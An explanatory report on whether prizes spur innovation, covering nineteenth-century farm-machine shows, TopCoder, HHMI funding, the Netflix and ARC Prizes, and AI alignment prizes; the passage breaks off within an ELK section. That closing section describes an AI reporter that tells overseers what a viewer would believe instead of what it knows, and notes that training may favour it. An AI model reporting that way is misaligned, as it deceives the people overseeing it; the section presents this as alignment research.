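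Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas (2011), in *Inducement Prizes and Innovation*, collected records of 15,032 entries and 1,986 awards from these shows and compared them with British patents. Doubling the prize money for a category of machine raised the number of entrants by about 7 percent, and each extra medal raised it by about 12 percent. The number of cash prizes mattered more than their size. On average, a prize covered about a third of the price of one machine, so inventors probably valued it mainly as advertising. Established manufacturers complained about the competition, and one said in 1856 that somebody would always be looking for an improvement.

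More entries need not mean more innovation, so Brunt and colleagues also counted patents in each category. Between 1856 and 1872, the Society rotated its prizes among three groups of machines on a three-year cycle it had set in 1855. It therefore could not shift prizes toward machines that were seeing a sudden burst of invention, where patents would have risen anyway. This makes extra patents in a prize year better evidence that the prizes caused them.

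| Change in prizes, 1856–72 | All patents | Patents renewed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| Twice the prize money | +0.8% | No clear effect |
| One more medal of any kind | +8% | +18% |
| One more gold medal | +16% | +23% |

Renewing a patent cost £50, so a renewal suggests that the owner thought the invention valuable. Gold medals also seem to have influenced inventors who never entered the contests. Each gold medal was associated with 36 percent more renewed patents in this group. Brunt and colleagues suggest that inventors learned from the prizes which machines were worth improving, much as mathematicians learn from the Millennium list which problems matter.

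These results are fragile. Over the whole century, neither money nor medals had a detectable effect on patents. Even in the rotation years, most of the medal estimates become too uncertain to distinguish from chance once the model also includes prize money. The 12 percent effect of gold medals on all patents remains, but the Society announced only 16 gold medals in the century covered by the surviving schedules. It also chose which fields to offer them in, and six were for harvesting machinery, where Britain lagged behind the United States.

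Inventors may also have saved up their patents for prize years. Suppose a category normally produces 30 patents a year, or 90 in a three-year cycle. A gold medal that raises the prize year's total by 16 percent adds about five. If inventors had delayed those five from the other two years, the three-year total would still be 90. Brunt and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. They also checked whether inventors had switched from other kinds of machine and found no clear sign of it. They conclude in their working paper that switching cannot explain the increase in patents, but in the published article (Brunt, Lerner and Nicholas 2012) they say more cautiously that it explains only part of the increase.

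The study therefore provides some evidence that prizes encourage engineering, and that a respected medal can matter more than cash. The figures may not apply to theory, because a medal helped a manufacturer sell ploughs and a theorist has no product to advertise.

### More rivals, less effort, more luck

Adding contestants can discourage effort, but it also increases the number of attempts. Suppose each contestant has a 1 percent chance of finding an exceptional solution. With 15 contestants, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99¹⁵, or 14 percent. With 20, it is 18 percent. But if the added competition lowers each contestant's chance to 0.7 percent, the chance with 20 is only 13 percent, and the sponsor would have done better with 15.

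*Incentives and Problem Uncertainty in Innovation Contests* (Boudreau, Lacetera and Lakhani, 2011) measured both effects on TopCoder, a website where programmers compete. Contestants had 75 minutes to solve three problems, and software scored their answers. The organisers divided them into virtual rooms of up to 20 people, who competed mainly against others in the same room. Some people who signed up did not appear, so rooms working on the same problem had different numbers of contestants for reasons unrelated to the problem. The data cover 645 problems and 9,661 combinations of room and problem.

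Boudreau and colleagues treated TopCoder problems that drew on several fields as more uncertain, because contestants had no standard method to follow. TopCoder's staff had labelled each problem by the kinds of knowledge it needed. One problem was to work out how many playing cards it would take to build a bridge of a given length over the edge of a table. It needed only simple mathematics, and 82 percent of the 264 answers were correct. Another, about passing and scoring in basketball, combined geometry, probability and the mathematics of networks. Of the 338 people who opened it, 47 solved it.

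| Effect of one more contestant | Average score | Best score |
|---|---|---|
| Problems from one field | −8.1 points | −5.5 points |
| Problems from several fields | −2.3 points | +2.2 points |
| All problems | −4.6 points | No clear effect |

Going from 15 to 20 contestants lowered the average score by about 23 points, or 8 percent of a typical room's average. On problems from several fields, the same increase raised the best score by about 11 points. The average score fell by a similar amount in contests without cash prizes, so contestants apparently responded to competition for rank as well as to money.

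*Incentives in Contests with Heterogeneous Solvers* shows that some highly skilled contestants may work harder when they face more rivals, because they expect to need a better result to win. This corrects an earlier model, which had predicted that everyone would make less effort. It also fits the finding by Boudreau, Lakhani and Menietti that the most skilled programmers did better against more rivals.

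The TopCoder results support opening a contest to many people when the sponsor wants a new idea. But nearly all the rooms had between 15 and 20 contestants, and the researchers inferred effort from scores instead of observing it. The uncertainty was also limited, because the problems' designers knew that a solution existed. Contestants had little more than an hour to find the right combination of techniques. A scientific problem may need a technique that nobody has invented, and each attempt may take years. Extra attempts would be even more valuable there, but adding competitors could also reduce effort much more, because a discouraged researcher can leave the field.

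### Room to fail early

A new idea often performs worse at first than the method it eventually replaces, so people paid for immediate results have good reason to keep improving the old method. Economists describe this as a choice between exploration (trying something unfamiliar) and exploitation (making the most of what already works).

In *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, Ederer and Manso (2013) tested how pay affects this choice by asking people in a Harvard laboratory to run a computer-simulated lemonade stand for 20 rounds. Each participant chose the location, recipe, colour and price, with more than six million possible combinations. In a letter, the previous manager recommended selling expensive, sour, green lemonade in the business district. The best strategy was to sell cheap, sweet, pink lemonade by the school, but someone who moved there without changing the recipe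 and price would earn less than by staying in the business district.

The experimenters assigned participants at random to different pay schemes.

| Pay | Participants | Share who ended at the school |
|---|---|---|
| Half the profits from all 20 rounds | 46 | 40% |
| A fixed wage | 51 | 60% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds only | 47 | 80% |
| Half the profits from the last 10 rounds, with dismissal after round 10 if early profits were low | 71 | 45% |
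| The same, with compensation for dismissal | 78 | 65% |

People who earned a share of profits from the start mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe. Those on a fixed wage could experiment freely but had less reason to be careful, and 55 percent of them kept full notes of their choices and profits, compared with 82 percent of those whose pay depended on the last ten rounds. This last scheme, which ignored early losses and rewarded later success, worked best, but the threat of dismissal removed most of its benefit.

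An inducement prize also does not penalize early failures, because only the final entry counts. But an entrant living on savings has to stop when the money runs out, and that pressure is more like the threat of dismissal. By this reasoning, a prize would encourage exploration most among people whose income does not depend on winning it.

The experiment lasted about an hour, and participants earned $24 on average. Ederer and Manso had also designed the game so that exploration would lead to better results, whereas in research the familiar method may be the best one. Huang and two colleagues registered a repeat of the experiment, *Replication of "Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?"* (2025), and planned for at least 379 participants in Shanghai and 144 in Massachusetts. The registry still listed it as ongoing in March 2026.

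Research funding is a more realistic comparison. In 1980 the geneticist Mario Capecchi asked the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to fund three projects. Reviewers advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, because they thought it almost certain to fail. Capecchi accepted the grant and put nearly all his effort into the third project. The method worked, and he shared a Nobel Prize for it in 2007. He later wrote that his NIH funding would have ended if he hadn't had strong results by the renewal date.

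*Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2009) compared NIH grants with funding from the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a private research organisation. A standard NIH grant typically lasted three years and paid for a specified project. Howard Hughes appointed scientists for five years, let them change direction, and was lenient at the first review. If it did not renew an appointment, it paid for two more years while the scientist looked for other funding.

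Azoulay and colleagues compared scientists funded by Howard Hughes with NIH scientists in the same fields who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers. They chose prizewinners because Howard Hughes picks outstanding people, who might outperform ordinary NIH scientists even without its funding. They gave more weight to the prizewinners who most resembled the Howard Hughes group before its appointment. They estimated that Howard Hughes funding led to 39 percent more papers overall, and 96 percent more papers among the most cited 1 percent. The funded scientists also moved towards less familiar subjects, judging by the keywords on their papers.

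Azoulay and colleagues also count "flops", papers cited less than anything the same scientist had published before the appointment. They take a 35 percent rise in flops as a sign of riskier research, but total output rose by 39 percent, so the proportion of flops hardly changed. The new keywords are better evidence of exploration.

The funding was not assigned at random, and the selection panels may have noticed promise that publication records do not show. Howard Hughes scientists also gained prestige and might have attracted more resources and better students. The study therefore cannot isolate the effect of patience. But its findings on working scientists agree with the laboratory result, which makes both more persuasive. Some awards called prizes offer similar freedom. *The Drawbacks of Project Funding for Epistemic Innovation* gives the example of the Louis-Jeantet Prize for Medicine,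 which includes more than half a million euros intended for future research.

### What follows a recognition prize

Jin, Ma and Uzzi (2021), in *Scientific prizes and the extraordinary growth of scientific topics*, studied 405 prizes awarded about 2,900 times between 1970 and 2007. They linked the prizes to 11,539 topics on which the winners had published at least ten papers. For each topic, they found five others in the same discipline that had grown at a similar rate over the ten years before the award but were not linked to a prize. Ten years after the award, the prizewinning topics were producing 40 percent more papers and attracting 37 percent more newcomers than the others. Growth was greater when the prize came with money or recognised recent work.

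This may reflect a committee's ability to recognise a promising topic. Two topics can have identical publication records even when specialists know that one has just had a breakthrough. Jin and colleagues therefore describe the relationship as non-causal. They also linked prizes to topics through the winner's publications, averaging about four topics per award, so some topics may have had little to do with the reason for the prize. For a smaller set of medical topics, they found that differences in NIH funding did not explain the growth.

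Prizewinners may publish less after they win. Borjas and Doran, in *Prizes and Productivity*, compared winners of the Fields Medal, which goes to mathematicians under 40, with similarly accomplished contenders who did not win. The two groups published at similar rates until the year of the award, after which the medallists published less and began to work on unfamiliar subjects. Measured by the number of papers, this is a loss, but the experiments on exploration suggest that it could be a benefit. A medallist has less to prove and can spend several years learning a new field.

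Neither study measures whether the hope of winning caused any research. That effect would come before the award and apply to losers as well as winners. The contenders for the Fields Medal had the same reason to work hard as the eventual medallists, so comparing the two groups doesn't measure how much the medal motivated either. That would require a comparison with similar mathematicians who had no chance of winning. A topic could also grow after a prize because of publicity alone, even if the winner had never thought about the prize.

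### Measuring new concepts

None of these studies counts new definitions, theories or proof methods. Patents for farm machines and scores in programming contests mostly record engineering progress. The lemonade experiment measured willingness to explore, but participants searched among options the experimenters had already created.

The Howard Hughes study comes closest to measuring conceptual progress. Azoulay and colleagues counted citations and also found that a wider range of journals cited the scientists' work after their appointment. The range of journals partly measures whether other people use an idea on different problems, but a paper can cite another only as background.

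For a sponsor of conceptual research, the evidence favours several years of secure funding over a larger final prize. If the sponsor holds a contest, the TopCoder results support admitting many different approaches, and the farm shows suggest that the standing of the judges may matter as much as the money. These are extrapolations from other kinds of work, and only the Howard Hughes result comes from a comparison of funding terms in basic research.

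To test directly whether prizes work, researchers could offer them for a random half of a long list of unsolved scientific problems, then compare how many in each half were solved within ten years. Suppose 5 percent of the problems without a prize would be solved in that time, and a prize would double that to 10 percent. Researchers would need about 430 problems in each half to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard. They would also need judges who could agree on what counted as a solution to each of the 860 problems.

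## Machine-learning leaderboards: the Netflix Prize and the ARC Prize

Machine learning suits inducement prizes because a sponsor can score entries automatically. The sponsor publishes part of a data set, holds back the rest, and ranks contestants on a leaderboard by how well their programs predict the hidden part. The Netflix Prize, which ran from 2006 to 2009, made this kind of contest famous and paid only for scores. The ARC Prize, which began in 2024, also pays for papers that judges select, so paying for scores and paying for papers can be compared within one contest.

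### The 10 percent target

In 2006 Netflix rented out DVDs by post and used a program called Cinematch to predict how many stars, from one to five, a customer would give a film. On 2 October it offered $1 million to anyone who could reduce Cinematch's error by 10 percent. It released about 100 million ratings that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 films. For another 2.8 million ratings, contestants saw the customer, the film and the date, and had to predict the stars.

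Netflix measured error by the square root of the mean squared error, or RMSE. If *r*ᵢ is a true rating, *p*ᵢ the prediction and *n* the number of ratings,

RMSE = √[((*p*₁ − *r*₁)² + … + (*p*ₙ − *r*ₙ)²)/*n*].

Suppose a program predicts 3.5, 4.2 and 2 stars for three films, and the customer gives them 4, 5 and 1. The errors are 0.5, 0.8 and 1, and their squares are 0.25, 0.64 and 1. The average of the squares is 0.63, and its square root, the RMSE, is 0.79.

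Cinematch's RMSE was 0.9525, which put the target at 0.8572. The leaderboard showed scores on only half of the hidden ratings. Netflix decided the winner on the other half, and contestants did not know which ratings were in which half, so it was hard to win by tuning a program to the leaderboard. *Netflix finishes (and starts)*, a post from the prize ceremony, puts the gap between the two sets of results at only 0.02 to 0.03 percent.

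### Filling in a table with matrix factorisation

A table with a row for each customer and a column for each film would have 8.5 billion cells, and Netflix had released a rating for about one cell in 85. Matrix factorisation predicts the rest by giving every customer and every film a short list of numbers. One of a film's numbers might reflect how much action it contains, and a customer's matching number might reflect how much that person likes action. The algorithm searches for the numbers that best reproduce the known ratings, and nobody chooses what they mean.

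The predicted rating is

*μ* + *b* + *c* + (*u*₁*v*₁ + *u*₂*v*₂ + …),

where *μ* is the average of all ratings, *b* is how generous the customer usually is, *c* is how well people usually rate the film, and the *u*s and *v*s are the customer's and the film's lists. If *μ* is 3.6, *b* is −0.2, *c* is 0.3, and the lists are (0.8, −0.5) and (0.5, 0.4), the lists contribute 0.4 − 0.2 = 0.2 and the prediction is 3.9 stars.

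If the customer gave five stars, the prediction was 1.1 too low. The algorithm changes each number in the customer's list in proportion to the error times the matching number in the film's list, and changes the film's list in the same way. With a step size of 0.1, the lists become (0.855, −0.456) and (0.588, 0.345). Even if *b* and *c* stay the same, the prediction rises to about 4.05. The algorithm repeats this for millions of ratings, with a penalty to keep the numbers from growing too large. With 50 numbers for each customer and film, about 25 million numbers represent 8.5 billion cells, so the algorithm has to find patterns that many customers share.

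Researchers had tried a related method on recommendations by 2000, but its standard algorithm needed a complete table of ratings. In December 2006 Brandyn Webb, a programmer competing under the name Simon Funk, explained on his blog how he had reached the top few places on the leaderboard with a short program that used only the known ratings. Other teams copied and extended the method. Yehuda Koren, for example, found that a person's choice of which films to rate is evidence of their taste, regardless of the ratings they give.

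The rules helped such ideas spread by requiring winners of the annual $50,000 Progress Prize to publish their methods. The final winners also published theirs. *The BellKor Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Koren, 2009) describes only the newest parts of their entry, because the entry also contained every predictor from their 2008 report.

### Hundreds of models and a tie

Koren's team, BellKor, won the 2007 Progress Prize with an 8.43 percent improvement. *Netflix* (2007), a blog post, quotes the team as saying that its solution blended 107 separate results. By the end of the contest, the winners were blending hundreds of results.

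Blending works because different programs make different mistakes. If two programs have the same RMSE, *e*, and neither tends to guess too high or too low, the RMSE of their average is

*e*√((1 + *ρ*)/2),

where *ρ* is the correlation between their errors. With *e* = 0.90 and a correlation of 0.95, averaging reduces the error to 0.889, an improvement of just over 1 percent. That was worth having, because the last 1.6 percentage points took the leading teams nearly two years.

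It also meant that a rival with a different method could be more valuable as a partner. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) recounts that BellKor won the 2008 Progress Prize together with BigChaos, and that both later merged with a third team, Pragmatic Theory. In June 2009 the combined team, BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos, passed 10 percent on the leaderboard, which gave everyone else 30 days to beat it. Dozens of other teams responded by merging into The Ensemble.

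According to KDnuggets (2009), BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos submitted its final entry 24 minutes before the contest closed, and The Ensemble followed 20 minutes later with a slightly better leaderboard score. On the ratings that decided the prize, both teams had an RMSE of 0.8567, an improvement of 10.06 percent. The rules compared scores to only four decimal places and awarded ties to the earlier submission, so BellKor's Pragmatic Chaos won the $1 million. An employer had again borne much of the risk by paying salaries. Fortune's *Box office boffo for brainiacs* (2009) reports that AT&T took part of the money because two of the winners had done the work there on company time.

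### What Netflix and others used

Popular Science's *Netflix Awards $1 Million Prize For Improved Recommendations Engine* (2009) reported that Netflix, when it awarded the prize, equated the improvement with twice as much customer satisfaction. But Netflix never deployed the winning blend. Xavier Amatriain and Justin Basilico, two of its engineers, explained in 2012 that the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the engineering effort. Netflix had instead adopted two methods from the 2007 blend, matrix factorisation and a type of neural network called a restricted Boltzmann machine. Their RMSEs were 0.8914 and 0.8990 separately and 0.88 together, so combining them achieved about three quarters of the improvement that Netflix had asked for.

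By then Netflix was also streaming films and could see what people watched, when they stopped and what they chose next. Predicted star ratings were therefore less useful to it than they had been in 2006, when it set the prize target and its business was mailing DVDs.

The contest also created a privacy risk that its scoring did not measure. Netflix had replaced customers' names with numbers, but in 2008 Arvind Narayanan and Vitaly Shmatikov showed that this gave little protection. Someone who knew eight of a customer's ratings and their dates could identify the right record 99 percent of the time, even if two of the ratings were wrong and the dates were off by up to two weeks. They identified two customers by comparing the data with public reviews on the website IMDb. In September 2009, Netflix announced a second $1 million contest that would have used personal details such as age and postcode.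 It cancelled the contest in March 2010 after a lawsuit and questions from the US Federal Trade Commission.

The blending was engineering progress. Matrix factorisation comes closer to conceptual progress, because researchers and companies soon used it to recommend music, books and other products. The contest did more to improve and spread the idea than to create it.

The clearest conceptual result earned no prize money, and a leaderboard had no way to reward it. In 2009 Emmanuel Candès and Benjamin Recht, who gave the Netflix table as an example, proved that a table with a simple enough hidden structure can be recovered exactly from a small random sample of its cells. For a square table with *n* rows whose structure needs *r* numbers per row and column, a number of cells proportional to *n*^1.2 × *r* × log *n* is enough, provided that the information is not concentrated in a few cells. The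 theorem does not apply directly to Netflix, since customers do not choose at random which films to rate and their tastes are never exactly that simple. But it founded the field of matrix completion, whose methods researchers later used in medical imaging and elsewhere. Candès was already working on recovering signals from few measurements, so he might well have reached the result without the contest.

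Netflix's data may have contributed as much to research as its prize money. The dataset was far larger than any earlier public set of ratings, and academics could use it without trying to win.

### Puzzles meant to need new ideas

In 2019 François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, published a set of puzzles called ARC, later ARC-AGI, to test how efficiently a system learns something new. He and the software entrepreneur Mike Knoop launched the ARC Prize in June 2024 with more than $1 million in prizes. They argued that making the AI of the time larger could not produce general intelligence. After the second contest, ARC Prize summed up their position as "New ideas still needed". ARC Prize has no connection with the Alignment Research Center.

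*ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026) describes puzzles that each show a few pairs of coloured grids, usually three. One rule turns the first grid of every pair into the second, and the solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every closed outline with yellow, or to slide each shape until it meets a wall. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. The solver has two attempts and must get every cell right. Even a three-by-three grid can be filled in a billion ways, so a solver has almost no chance of guessing the answer.

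Each puzzle has a different rule, and the puzzles that decide the contest are secret. People need no special knowledge to solve them. For ARC-AGI-2, the harder set introduced in 2025, the organisers kept only puzzles that at least two members of the public had solved.

Entries run on the contest website Kaggle with limited hardware and no internet access, so they cannot call a commercial model. The grand prize required a score of 85 percent.

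| | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teams | 1,430 | 1,455 | 8,466 in two competitions |
| Top score | 55.5% on ARC-AGI-1 | 24.0% on ARC-AGI-2 | 91.25% on ARC-AGI-2, 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3 |
| Papers | 47 | 90 | 708 |
| Grand prize | Unclaimed | Unclaimed | Won for ARC-AGI-2, unclaimed for ARC-AGI-3 |

ARC Prize (2024) reports that the best score rose from 33 to 55.5 percent during the 2024 contest. MindsAI, which reached 55.5 percent, chose not to publish its method, so first prize went to another team, the ARChitects, with 53.5 percent. Entrants must now publish their solutions before they receive an official score. ARC Prize also acknowledged a flaw in the test, ARC-AGI-1. Programs that tried huge numbers of possible rules had together solved 49 percent of the secret puzzles in a 2020 contest, so a high score required fewer new ideas than the organisers had hoped.

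### Training on the puzzle itself

The top-scoring programs in both 2024 and 2025 relied on test-time training, adjusting a trained network's weights for each new puzzle before answering it.

A puzzle supplies only about three examples, so the program has to make its own practice puzzles. With three examples, it can hide each one in turn and keep the other two as the examples, which gives three practice puzzles. Rotating and reflecting the grids turns these into 24, and swapping colours makes many more. The program trains a copy of the network on these puzzles, uses it to answer the real one, and then discards the copy.

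A paper on this method by Ekin Akyürek and colleagues won second prize in the 2024 paper awards. A language model with 8 billion weights solved 53 percent of the public ARC-AGI-1 puzzles using the method, up to six times as many as it solved without it. The researchers later tested the method on a separate collection of hard language and reasoning tasks, where it raised accuracy from 50.5 to 57.8 percent.

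Other contestants took it up, and each of the top three teams in 2025 used it or built on a system that did. *ARCANA* (2026), a solver for ARC-AGI-2, lists it among its two most important components and reports a loss of 7.5 percent without it. But the method predates the contest. Yu Sun and colleagues had used the name in 2020 for a technique in image recognition, and MindsAI had applied the idea to ARC before the prize existed. In July 2024, a month after the launch, Google DeepMind announced that its mathematics system AlphaProof had trained on variations of each problem while trying to solve it. DeepMind must have been working on this, which is much the same idea, before the ARC Prize could have had any influence.

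### A network with 7 million weights

Alexia Jolicoeur-Martineau won first prize in the 2025 paper awards for the Tiny Recursive Model, or TRM. It has about 7 million weights, while language models typically have billions. TRM keeps two things as it works: a current answer, *y*, and a set of notes, *z*, in the form of numbers. Given a puzzle *x*, it repeats two steps:

1. Update the notes several times, using *x*, *y* and *z*.
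2. Update the answer, using *y* and *z*.

It makes up to 16 rounds of improvements like this, much as someone solving a sudoku in pencil writes possible digits in the margins and corrects the grid as they go. One small network does both jobs and takes its own output as input, so it can do a long calculation with few weights. During training, the algorithm corrects the answer after every round.

TRM simplified the earlier Hierarchical Reasoning Model, which used two networks running at different speeds. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* (2026) reports that the earlier model had 27 million weights and scored 40.3 percent on ARC-AGI-1, compared with 44.6 percent for TRM. On ARC-AGI-2, TRM scored about 8 percent.

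Researchers quickly built on TRM. *Tiny Recursive Reasoning with Mamba-2 Attention Hybrid* replaced part of the network with a different design. *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models* (2026) lists several other successors, including one that produces a range of possible answers and another that trains the network until its answer stops changing. Most keep the split between answer and notes. TRM also works on sudoku and mazes, so it partly meets the test for conceptual progress, although all of these are small puzzles with one correct answer.

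It is less clear that the repeated updating explains the scores. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (2025) points out that TRM also relies on many altered copies of the puzzles, corrections during training, and combining many answers at the end. In *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*, Vakde matched TRM's score with a small standard network that has no such loop. He trained it from scratch in 90 minutes on one graphics card. Researchers may therefore have adopted TRM's most distinctive part while much of its performance came from other parts.

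### Scores and papers in the same contest

The 2025 prizes show that different kinds of payment reward different work. ARC Prize (2025) gave $25,000 to NVARC, the team with the highest score, and $50,000 to Jolicoeur-Martineau for TRM, which scored about a third as high on ARC-AGI-2. A prize for scores alone would have paid far less for TRM, or nothing.

NVARC was a two-person team from the chipmaker NVIDIA. They started from the ARChitects' 2024 method, generated many artificial puzzles for training, and added components based on TRM. NVIDIA describes the main model as a fine-tuned version of one with 4 billion weights. It solved 24 percent of the puzzles at 20 cents per puzzle. This was skilful engineering, but it depended on the ARChitects' published method and on TRM, which won one of the same year's paper awards.

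Third prize for papers went to CompressARC, a system with 76,000 weights that start at random and are trained on a single puzzle for about 20 minutes. Training searches for the shortest description of the puzzle, on the principle that a pattern with a short description is more likely to be the intended rule. CompressARC solved 20 percent of a set of ARC-AGI-1 puzzles without training on any puzzle other than the one it was solving.

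The judges still used scores. A network with 76,000 weights is interesting because it solves a fifth of the puzzles, and readers would have less reason to take an idea seriously if it solved none. In 2026, the White-Box Estimation Challenge, an interpretability contest, also split its prizes between scores and judged work.

Publishing helped the score prizes as well. In *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, Case and Danger built a solver that searches for short programs and uses no neural network. On its own, it solved 13.33 percent of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles. Combined with NVARC's entry, it scored 31.53 percent on the 2026 leaderboard. As with the Netflix Prize, two methods do better together when they fail on different problems.

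### The 2026 results

ARC Prize's 2025 report concluded that reaching 85 percent on ARC-AGI-2 had become mainly an engineering problem, but that doing so efficiently still needed new ideas. Within a year, four teams had passed 85 percent, according to the 4 December results reported in *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026). Yi-Chia Chen came first with 91.25 percent and received roughly $450,000 across the score and paper prizes.

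The 2026 contest also had a track for ARC-AGI-3, which replaces the static puzzles with simple video games. An agent receives a grid of coloured cells and a list of permitted actions, but not the rules or the aim. The score compares the number of actions the agent needs with the number people needed on their first try. Tufa Labs won this track with 72.56 percent, but nobody won the $700,000 grand prize, which required 100 percent.

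Tufa Labs had already won the first of two milestone prizes, for the leading entries at the end of June. Its agent used Qwen 3.6, an open model with 27 billion weights, to write and run small programs as it played. ARC Prize (2026) records the team's view that its gains came from better base models and from letting the model see images of the game. Tools the team had designed by hand made the results worse. If the same was true of other entries, much of the contest's progress in 2026 came from companies training general models for other purposes.

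The commercial models improved even faster. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports a best verified score of 0.51 percent in March and 7.78 percent in July. By September, GPT-6 Astra had reached 62.7 percent.

| Model | Standard setup | Adapted setup |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
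| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a model in the standard setup carries forward only the notes it writes. The adapted setup also preserves the model's earlier reasoning and condenses the history when it grows long. ARC Prize uses the standard setup to compare companies' models on equal terms, and Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest score there, at 81.2 percent. These runs could not win the grand prize because contest entries must be open and work offline.

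### Whether the prize helped the leading models

ARC Prize wrote in 2024 that it had "in part catalyzed" a shift in AI research towards systems that search and reason. The timing makes this doubtful for the first such system, OpenAI's o1-preview, which writes out long chains of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released it three months after the prize began and must have started work on it well before the prize. o1 also keeps its weights fixed while it reasons, whereas the contestants used test-time training, which updates them.

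The puzzles had a more visible effect. Four leading AI companies reported their models' ARC-AGI scores in 2025, and OpenAI had trained its o3 model partly on public ARC puzzles. Chollet and colleagues also found that Gemini 3 Deep Think used the correct ARC colour for each number, although the test did not mention ARC or any colours. They took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. The companies had therefore adopted the prize's target and practice material, but this does not show that they adopted its entrants' ideas.

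Some of the later gains came from methods close to those in the contest. Zeng and colleagues' system has a model write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happens in the game, and plan with it. Chollet had long argued for combining neural networks with programs in this way. NVIDIA (2026) used its own system to raise Claude Opus 5's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 30 to 100 percent. Jean-François Puget of NVARC worked on that system, which directly links the contest to this gain, though the gain came from the software around the model and not from the model itself.

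GPT-6 Astra also wrote rules for the games in a shorthand it had devised, without anyone supplying a method from the contest. A model trained on large amounts of code and mathematics might well learn to do this without the contest. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes an earlier jump to the same two settings as in the adapted setup, which keep the model's reasoning and condense its history. Both are useful for any long task. The companies do not publish their training methods in full, so test-time training or something like TRM could have influenced them, but there is no good evidence that either did.

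The prize's ideas are easier to see in small models. In 2026, a network with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69 percent on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. That was higher than the score NVARC's 4-billion-weight model got on the secret puzzles a year earlier. ARC Prize thought new ideas were still needed to improve efficiency, and large general models contribute least there.

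ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in early 2027, with tasks that require a system to invent an idea, not just apply a known one. Such a test could show that a machine had made a discovery, but contestants might still win by running a better model that someone else trained.

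## AI safety and interpretability prizes decided by judges

Judges choose the winners of most AI safety prizes because few questions in the field have an answer that a program can score. Much of the work concerns alignment, or getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers intend. Since 2017, sponsors have offered prizes for essays, training methods, test questions and explanations, and researchers have argued over whether the money brought in new people or new ideas.

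### The AI Alignment Prize

In November 2017 Zvi Mowshowitz and Vladimir Slepnev began offering prizes for technical, philosophical or strategic ideas about alignment. Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher who later founded the Alignment Research Center, funded the prizes. Entrants had to publish their work, but a blog post was enough.

| Round | Entries | Prizes | Paid | Paid per entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|
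| November–December 2017 | More than 40 | 6 | $15,000 | Under $375 |
| January–March 2018 | 37 | 5 | $15,000 | $405 |
| April–June 2018 | 12 | 2 | $10,000 | $833 |
| July–December 2018 | 10 | 4 | $20,000 | $2,000 |

The four rounds add up to $60,000, although LessWrong's *2017-2019 AI Alignment Prize* gives the total as $50,000.

Mowshowitz, Slepnev and Christiano gave the first prize of $5,000 to Scott Garrabrant for an essay on Goodhart's law (*Announcement AI alignment prize winners and next round*, 2018). The law holds that a measure becomes a worse guide to a goal once people aim at the measure. Garrabrant identified four ways this can happen. Picking the highest scores also picks the luckiest ones, a relationship may break down at extreme values, raising the measure may do nothing to advance the goal, and other people may game the measure.

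Garrabrant said he probably would not have finished the essay without the prize, since it had sat 20 percent written for months. He and David Manheim then turned it into a formal paper, which researchers in AI and other fields have cited. This is a small piece of conceptual progress for very little money. But Garrabrant was already a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, so the prize did not bring a new person into the field.

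Vanessa Kosoy of the same institute won $7,500 in the third round for an essay setting out a research programme (Mowshowitz and Slepnev, 2018). She later said that without the prize she would probably not have written it, or would have written it much later, because she was reluctant to publish anything without substantial theorems.

Alexander Turner, who won the other $2,500 in that round, is the best example of a newcomer. He was studying and doing research on molecule design, and worked on alignment in his spare time for five to ten hours a week. He proposed limiting an AI system to kinds of changes on an approved list, to prevent damaging side effects. He won again in the fourth round for a method that penalises a system for changing its ability to achieve other goals, and went on to a career in alignment research. However, he had developed his first idea for an application to a research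 centre and a statistics project, so the prize encouraged work he had already begun.

### A diamond, a camera and two kinds of answer

In 2022, the Alignment Research Center ran a contest on a narrower question, eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), and paid much more. ELK means getting an AI system to report what it knows even when people cannot check the answer.

In the centre's main example, an AI system protects a diamond in a vault by controlling traps and other defences against thieves. One network, the predictor, forecasts what the security camera will show after a given series of actions, and people choose actions whose forecast looks good. Suppose a thief takes the diamond and puts a screen showing a picture of it in front of the camera. The forecast video looks fine, but the predictor's activations may contain the information that the diamond is gone, because the predictor had to predict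 what the thief would do.

An obvious remedy is to train a second network, the reporter, to read those activations and answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" People can supply correct answers for training only when they know what happened, so two very different reporters would do equally well in training. One is a direct translator, which answers from the predictor's information about what happened, and the other is a human simulator, which answers with what a person watching the video would believe.

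| What happens | What the camera shows | Human simulator | Direct translator |
|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | "Yes" | "Yes" |
| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | Diamond | "Yes" | "No" |

The training examples do not include cases like the second row, because the people would get those wrong too. Astral Codex Ten's *ELK And The Problem Of Truthful AI* points out that training on correct examples therefore does not favour a system that reports the truth over one that reports what the questioner thinks is true. Training may even favour the human simulator if it is simpler or faster to compute.

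### Paying for proposals that fail in a new way

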